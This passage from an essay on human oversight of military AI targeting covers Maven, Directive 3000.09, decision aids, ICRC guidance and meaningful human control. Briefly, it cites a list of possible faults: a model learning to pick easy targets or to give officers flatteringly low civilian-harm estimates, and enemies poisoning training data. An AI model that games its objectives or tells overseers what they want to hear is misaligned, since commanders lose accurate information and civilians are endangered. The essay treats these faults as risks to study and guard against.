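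The program can also learn the original mistake during training. If engineers teach it to recognise military sites using labels from the old database, some of its examples of "base" may be pictures of schools. Lavender's training data reportedly had a similar fault. Programs from different companies could share this weakness if they were trained on the same records.

A recheck should also judge the building before it receives the existing label. A language model that is given the label "Revolutionary Guard facility" and asked for inconsistencies may interpret a playground as a parade ground. Without the label, it would have to state what the building looks like, and a separate step could compare that answer with the label. There is no public information on whether Maven's new checks work this way.

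Even an independent check creates work for people. If a list of 1,000 targets includes 10 civilian buildings, a check that catches 90 per cent of those buildings and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other targets will produce about 59 flags, of which 9 are correct. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take analysts about 20 hours. That is little time to spend to identify 9 buildings full of civilians, but the command needs enough analysts to do the work. If only one is available and the strikes begin tomorrow, that person will be under pressure to dismiss flags quickly, especially since five in six are false.

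The tenth building has now passed two checks, so an officer may examine it less closely than before. Tests of the new procedure should therefore measure omission errors on buildings like this one.

Maven still cannot correct the military's main database. If an analyst uses it to discover that a base has become a clinic, the old label will remain in the database until someone changes it by hand, and another command could use it the following week. This was the original fault at Minab, where the right information reportedly existed in a system that did not feed the main database. A rule that suspended a target in every system as soon as one analyst challenged it would do more to address this fault than a better image classifier.

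The claim that AI makes targeting safer also needs evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American experiments with military AI in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased when the technology arrived, though other changes in the campaign could have caused the rise. Central Command could provide better evidence by publishing how many planned targets the new checks have removed and how many errors they have missed.

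### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported another case from the Iran war, citing four anonymous sources. A false intelligence report had nearly led the US military to board a Chinese vessel in the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the ship's cargo and had wrongly identified the material as components related to nuclear weapons. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

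The error at Minab involved old data and the one about the cargo a new false claim, but both entered at the analysis stage and reached the people planning an operation as intelligence. An officer who reads that a ship is carrying nuclear components may have no reason to suspect that a chatbot contributed to the sentence. If the report had marked that passage and linked it to the original intelligence, a second analyst could have checked the source and judged the cargo without the chatbot's help.

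The near miss is weak evidence that existing checks work, because they may have worked this once only because an interception takes time to prepare and gives people more chances to ask questions than a missile strike does. To learn more, the military would have to establish who found the mistake, what made that person look, and whether a rule required the check. If the mistake was found by luck, a similar report could get through next time.

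## What the rules require of the human

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that no American rule requires a human to be in the loop before a weapon attacks, although Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often refer to one. They usually mean Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). The directive applies to weapons that select or attack targets with some independence, but not to most of the software that helps officers choose targets.

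### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase ambiguous in both versions of the directive. According to CNAS (2023), an American think tank, changing the phrase would have been very significant because it has been a centrepiece of the American position in United Nations talks.

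The wording is vague because the same sentence has to cover a ship's gun with seconds to fire and a bombing raid that staff plan for weeks. An officer can also exercise judgement before the weapon fires, by deciding where to switch it on and for how long. But such flexible wording gives an official few grounds for rejecting a design. It also applies to what the design allows, so a weapon still complies if its operator never uses the opportunity to judge.

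The definitions are more precise, and depend on who selects the target:

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Nearest loop term |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator picks a particular target or group | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, but an operator can stop it | On the loop |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Out of the loop |

A particular column of tanks counts as a group that an operator can select, but a model of tank does not. In the European Defence Agency's scenario, the explosive drone would be semi-autonomous while it chased the carrier its operator had confirmed. It would be autonomous if its designers meant it to choose another carrier after losing the first.

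### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

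Before development, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgement and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also keep to the time and area its operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. If engineers later make a substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment, it may need both approvals again.

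Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and devices that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The exemption closest to the cases of 1988 and 2003 covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles.

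These defensive weapons may select only "materiel" (equipment) as targets, and Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit that description. But crewed aircraft are also equipment, so the exemption covers systems that could repeat the mistakes of 2003.

Whether a weapon is exempt also depends on how the armed forces intend to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some fielded weapons could act fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because, under doctrine, operators select the targets. The directive forbids commanders to use such a weapon autonomously without the required approval, but written instructions may be all that prevents it.

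The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". In early 2023, Breaking Defense (2023) could not establish whether any weapon had ever gone through the review. If none had, either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. A legislative provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the defence secretary to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and the expected duration. Without such notices, outsiders cannot tell whether the review is stopping bad weapons or is simply not being used.

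### What the tests have to show

A waiver removes the senior review but leaves the testing rules in force, and those rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. They must check that software changes have not weakened any critical safety feature. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it.

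The operator's controls should make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Echo Battery's controls did not make this clear in 2003, when the system fired as soon as the crew made a launcher ready.

The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking anything. It sets no maximum error rate, so officials have to set the thresholds separately.

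The directive's requirements for the crew are even looser. Before fielding, the three officials verify that the controls and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement. A crew with clear displays, a stop button and a completed course might meet these requirements even if nobody had counted how many attacks on wrong targets it stopped. The directive does not require a test with deliberately planted errors, which would provide that count.

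### Decision aids and the law of targeting

The directive applies only to weapons. It covers a weapon's own software for identifying targets and pointing them out to an operator, but not a separate program that recommends targets. If officers fire a cruise missile at a target that such a program recommended, the testing rules apply to the missile but not to the program.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, call this a critical gap. They think policymakers have wrongly assumed that an aid preserves human judgement because a person makes the final choice. In their example, an aid combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, estimates the civilian harm for each, and suggests weapons. When a target is about to move, the aid limits the options to aircraft already nearby, whose bombs have a larger blast.

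An officer, a commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra risk, but all three rely on the software's estimate of it. If that estimate is too low, they may not notice, even after careful discussion.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also list faults that AI developers look for in advanced models. An enemy could corrupt the training data. A model could learn to select minor targets that are easy to confirm over important ones, or to give officers low estimates of civilian harm because that is what the officers want to hear. The evidence for these faults comes from experiments, so it shows that they could occur in a targeting system but not how often they do.

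They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision aids. The extended directive would require the military to name one person accountable for each attack involving AI-generated targets, have people carefully review every such target at each stage, and keep records of the software's reasoning. Lawyers would have to review each aid as a "means or method of warfare", the legal category that includes weapons and ways of using them.

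The law already governs an officer's decision, whatever tool the officer uses. The International Committee of the Red Cross explains how international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to decision aids in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned. People who plan or carry out an attack must take all feasible precautions to avoid civilian harm and must assess the information available from all sources. They must also judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

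A program can inform these judgements, but a person must make them, and that person's commanders share the responsibility. The ICRC considers that an officer is unlikely to satisfy the law by relying on a single aid's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target. An officer who did so could not excuse the attack by pointing out that Directive 3000.09 does not mention decision aids.

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) expects armed forces to write rules for assigning responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems, similar to the rules they already have for ship groundings and aircraft crashes.

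This reply is right about who is accountable for an attack. It is much weaker on prevention, because an officer at a console cannot find out how often an aid fails in bad weather or on civilian buildings, so someone has to test that before the officer starts work. The ICRC itself does not regard the legal duties as enough, since it also asks for technical standards and design changes. It acknowledges that how people use these aids could make it harder to hold an individual criminally responsible.

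Rosen and Anderson-Samways's remedy also has a weakness. As with the orders in Skitka's experiment, telling officers to review every target carefully does not ensure that they do. Extending the testing rules would probably achieve more. Semi-autonomous weapons already need realistic tests but no senior review, and the Pentagon could treat software that proposes or ranks targets the same way. Three busy senior officials would then not have to review every planning tool.

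CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and recommends treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would include the software, but it would be hard to say where the weapon begins, since the outdated database entry for the Minab school was also part of the chain.

### The order to revise the directive in 2026

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The order followed a dispute over how far AI companies could restrict military use of their products. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth told the Pentagon in January to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March the Pentagon took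 coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger to American and allied personnel if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the defence bill Congress was considering would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, but would refer to human judgement without explaining what it involves.

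The update was due by 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording is the latest available.

Other parts of the memorandum may matter more for decision aids. It orders a separate policy on AI in national security systems, standard methods for testing those systems, and training in what AI can and cannot do. These measures could apply to a program such as Maven even if the revised directive still covers only weapons.

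The memorandum also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A person on the loop can do both, so a system can meet this requirement without human approval in advance. If the new test methods measure only the software's reliability, they will not show how well its users catch mistakes.

### International texts on automation bias

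Two international texts address automation bias directly. The first is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote it as saying that states should train people who "use or approve the use of" military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias.

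This covers decision aids as well as weapons, and it covers the senior officer who signs a strike order without using the software. A training course for console operators could easily leave that officer out.

The second text is a May 2025 draft from talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". A rule based on the draft might not apply to a program that only recommends targets, because the talks concern autonomous weapons. The draft also binds no government, and negotiators can change it.

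The draft is more demanding than the declaration in one respect. To detect automation bias, a government has to measure how people respond to wrong advice, whereas it can train people without checking whether the training worked. The word "or" weakens this requirement, because a government could choose to mitigate the bias instead of detecting it, and do so only by offering a training course. Skitka's crew study suggests that such a course would reduce the bias but not remove it.

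### Two conditions for meaningful human control

The ICRC considers meaningful human control essential in decisions that put people's lives at risk in war. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises their responsibility for the effects.

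Neither condition requires approval. A ship's gun could meet both without anyone approving each shot, if it reliably fires only at incoming missiles and the captain who switches it on knows when it is likely to fail. Both conditions could go unmet when an officer approves a name after hearing a male voice, because the software would not be responding to the reason for sparing civilians and the officer would not understand how it had chosen the name.

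The conditions are harder to apply when people disagree about which reasons are relevant. According to its users, Lavender responded very well to commanders' demand for more targets. It failed the tracking condition only if those commanders should have given more weight to the lives of wrongly identified men and their families. That is a moral and legal judgement, which people applying the theory cannot make by examining the software.

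Tracing can also be too easy to satisfy, because in a large weapons programme someone usually understands a given fault. Patriot's testers reportedly knew that the system confused aircraft with anti-radiation missiles, but this did not help the crew that fired at the Tornado. Knowing about a fault gives a person control only if they can change the system, stop the attack, or warn someone who can do either.

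### Five questions about an approval

An inspector cannot directly observe whether a system responds to the right reasons. The ICRC's recommendations are easier to check. It wants users to have time to deliberate, a second source to compare with the output, an understanding of the aid's limits, and the practical ability to disregard it. Adding a test of performance gives five questions, each with evidence that could answer it and a substitute that could mislead:

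| Question | Useful evidence | Misleading substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Does the approver have time? | Time per decision in the busiest hour | Average time over a shift |
| Is there independent evidence? | A source that the software did not use | The same data on a second screen |
| Does the approver know the system's limits? | Correct predictions of which cases it will get wrong | A training certificate |
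| Can the approver refuse? | Refusals that superiors upheld | A "reject" button |
| Does the approver catch errors? | Results on seeded errors and correct advice | A long period without complaints |

An officer may have much less time per recommendation in the busiest hour than the shift average suggests. An officer who handles 240 recommendations in a 12-hour shift has an average of three minutes for each. If 120 of them arrive in a single hour, the officer has only 30 seconds for each of those, and that hour may be when the battle is most confused.

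Inspectors cannot easily judge a crew's power to refuse an aid's advice by counting refusals, because a crew may refuse nothing if the advice is excellent or if the commander punishes delay. They could look at what happened after earlier refusals. If superiors routinely overruled them, or moved the officers who made them to other jobs, the next officer will expect the same and may be reluctant to refuse.

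Knowing the system's limits is the hardest requirement to meet with machine learning, in which a program builds its own rules from examples. The ICRC warns that such programs can fail in ways that testers cannot anticipate. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the ICRC-commissioned report, adds that a complex aid may merge several analyses into one output, so the user can only choose whether to trust the system.

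The ICRC gives the example of an aid that reports 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. The officer has to decide whether the vehicle is a tank, whether it belongs to the enemy, whether it is a threat, and whether artillery is the right response. The 85 per cent could come from about 95 per cent confidence in each of the first three judgements, if they are independent, or from near-certainty that the vehicle is a tank and real doubt about whose it is. A separate figure for each of the three would show the officer which one to check.

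A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. More time, for example, would not have exposed the error in the Minab file. The first four questions test whether a person can make a real decision, and the fifth tests whether that person actually makes one.

Even the fifth question covers only part of an approval. Testers can plant a school labelled as a barracks because they know the right answer. They have no known right answer to whether ten expected civilian deaths would be excessive for a particular military gain. To assess that judgement, they could ask experienced commanders and lawyers to examine officers' written reasons, and could compare how different officers decide the same case. Wide disagreement would suggest that officers were applying different standards, though agreement would not prove that a decision was lawful.

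### When approval saves lives and when it costs them

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement, starting with a mistake he made while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. In 2009, he authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all indicated enemy movement. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

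Ramos thinks software might have helped him by flagging contradictions, but he believes a person should still make the choice to kill in close combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers judge such scenes from behaviour and context, while a program compares them with patterns it has learned.

His error does not refute this, since a machine with the same inputs might have fired too. But it does show that a person with experience, several sources and full authority can still be wrong. His argument is stronger on responsibility, because he could answer for the order in a way that no program can.

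Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where fewer things could cause errors. The Patriot shoot-downs are a reason for caution even in the air, since the software misidentified aircraft.

Kahn thinks the phrase "human in the loop" gives a false sense of security. Involving a person does not by itself reduce the risk, and can increase the load on someone already under stress. Her example is the launch of an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, when a computer sets the jet's angle as a catapult throws it off the deck. Under the Navy's manual, the pilot must "remain out of the loop" but watch closely, because a correction by hand makes a crash more likely.

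The example shows that giving a person control can make the outcome worse. It is less useful for targeting, where the situation changes each time and someone has to decide who is a lawful target. The closest military equivalent is missile defence, because the task is narrow and a delay can be fatal. If eight missiles arrive within 40 seconds and each approval takes ten seconds, one officer can approve only four interceptions, even with perfect judgement.

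Whether automatic fire saves lives overall depends on how often real attacks come. Suppose it stops 95 per cent of attacks on a base, fire requiring approval stops 80 per cent, and each attack that gets through kills 30 people. Suppose also that automatic fire has a one in 10,000 chance each day of destroying an airliner with 150 people aboard, which human approval would always prevent.

| Over 1,000 days | Extra deaths from requiring approval | Extra deaths from automatic fire |
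|---|---|---|
| Five attacks | 22.5 | 15 |
| One attack | 4.5 | 15 |

With these invented figures, automatic fire is safer than requiring human approval if attacks come more often than about once in 300 days. If approval prevents only half of the mistaken shots, that threshold falls to once in 600 days, so a poor human check strengthens the case for automatic fire.

The balance can change within a day, for example when an attack ends and airliners return. The directive's exemption for defensive weapons lets a commander respond by switching the system between modes. There is often more time and information for this decision than for a decision to fire. The decision to switch should specify the area, the permitted targets and an end time, so that the system does not stay on automatic if someone forgets to turn it off.
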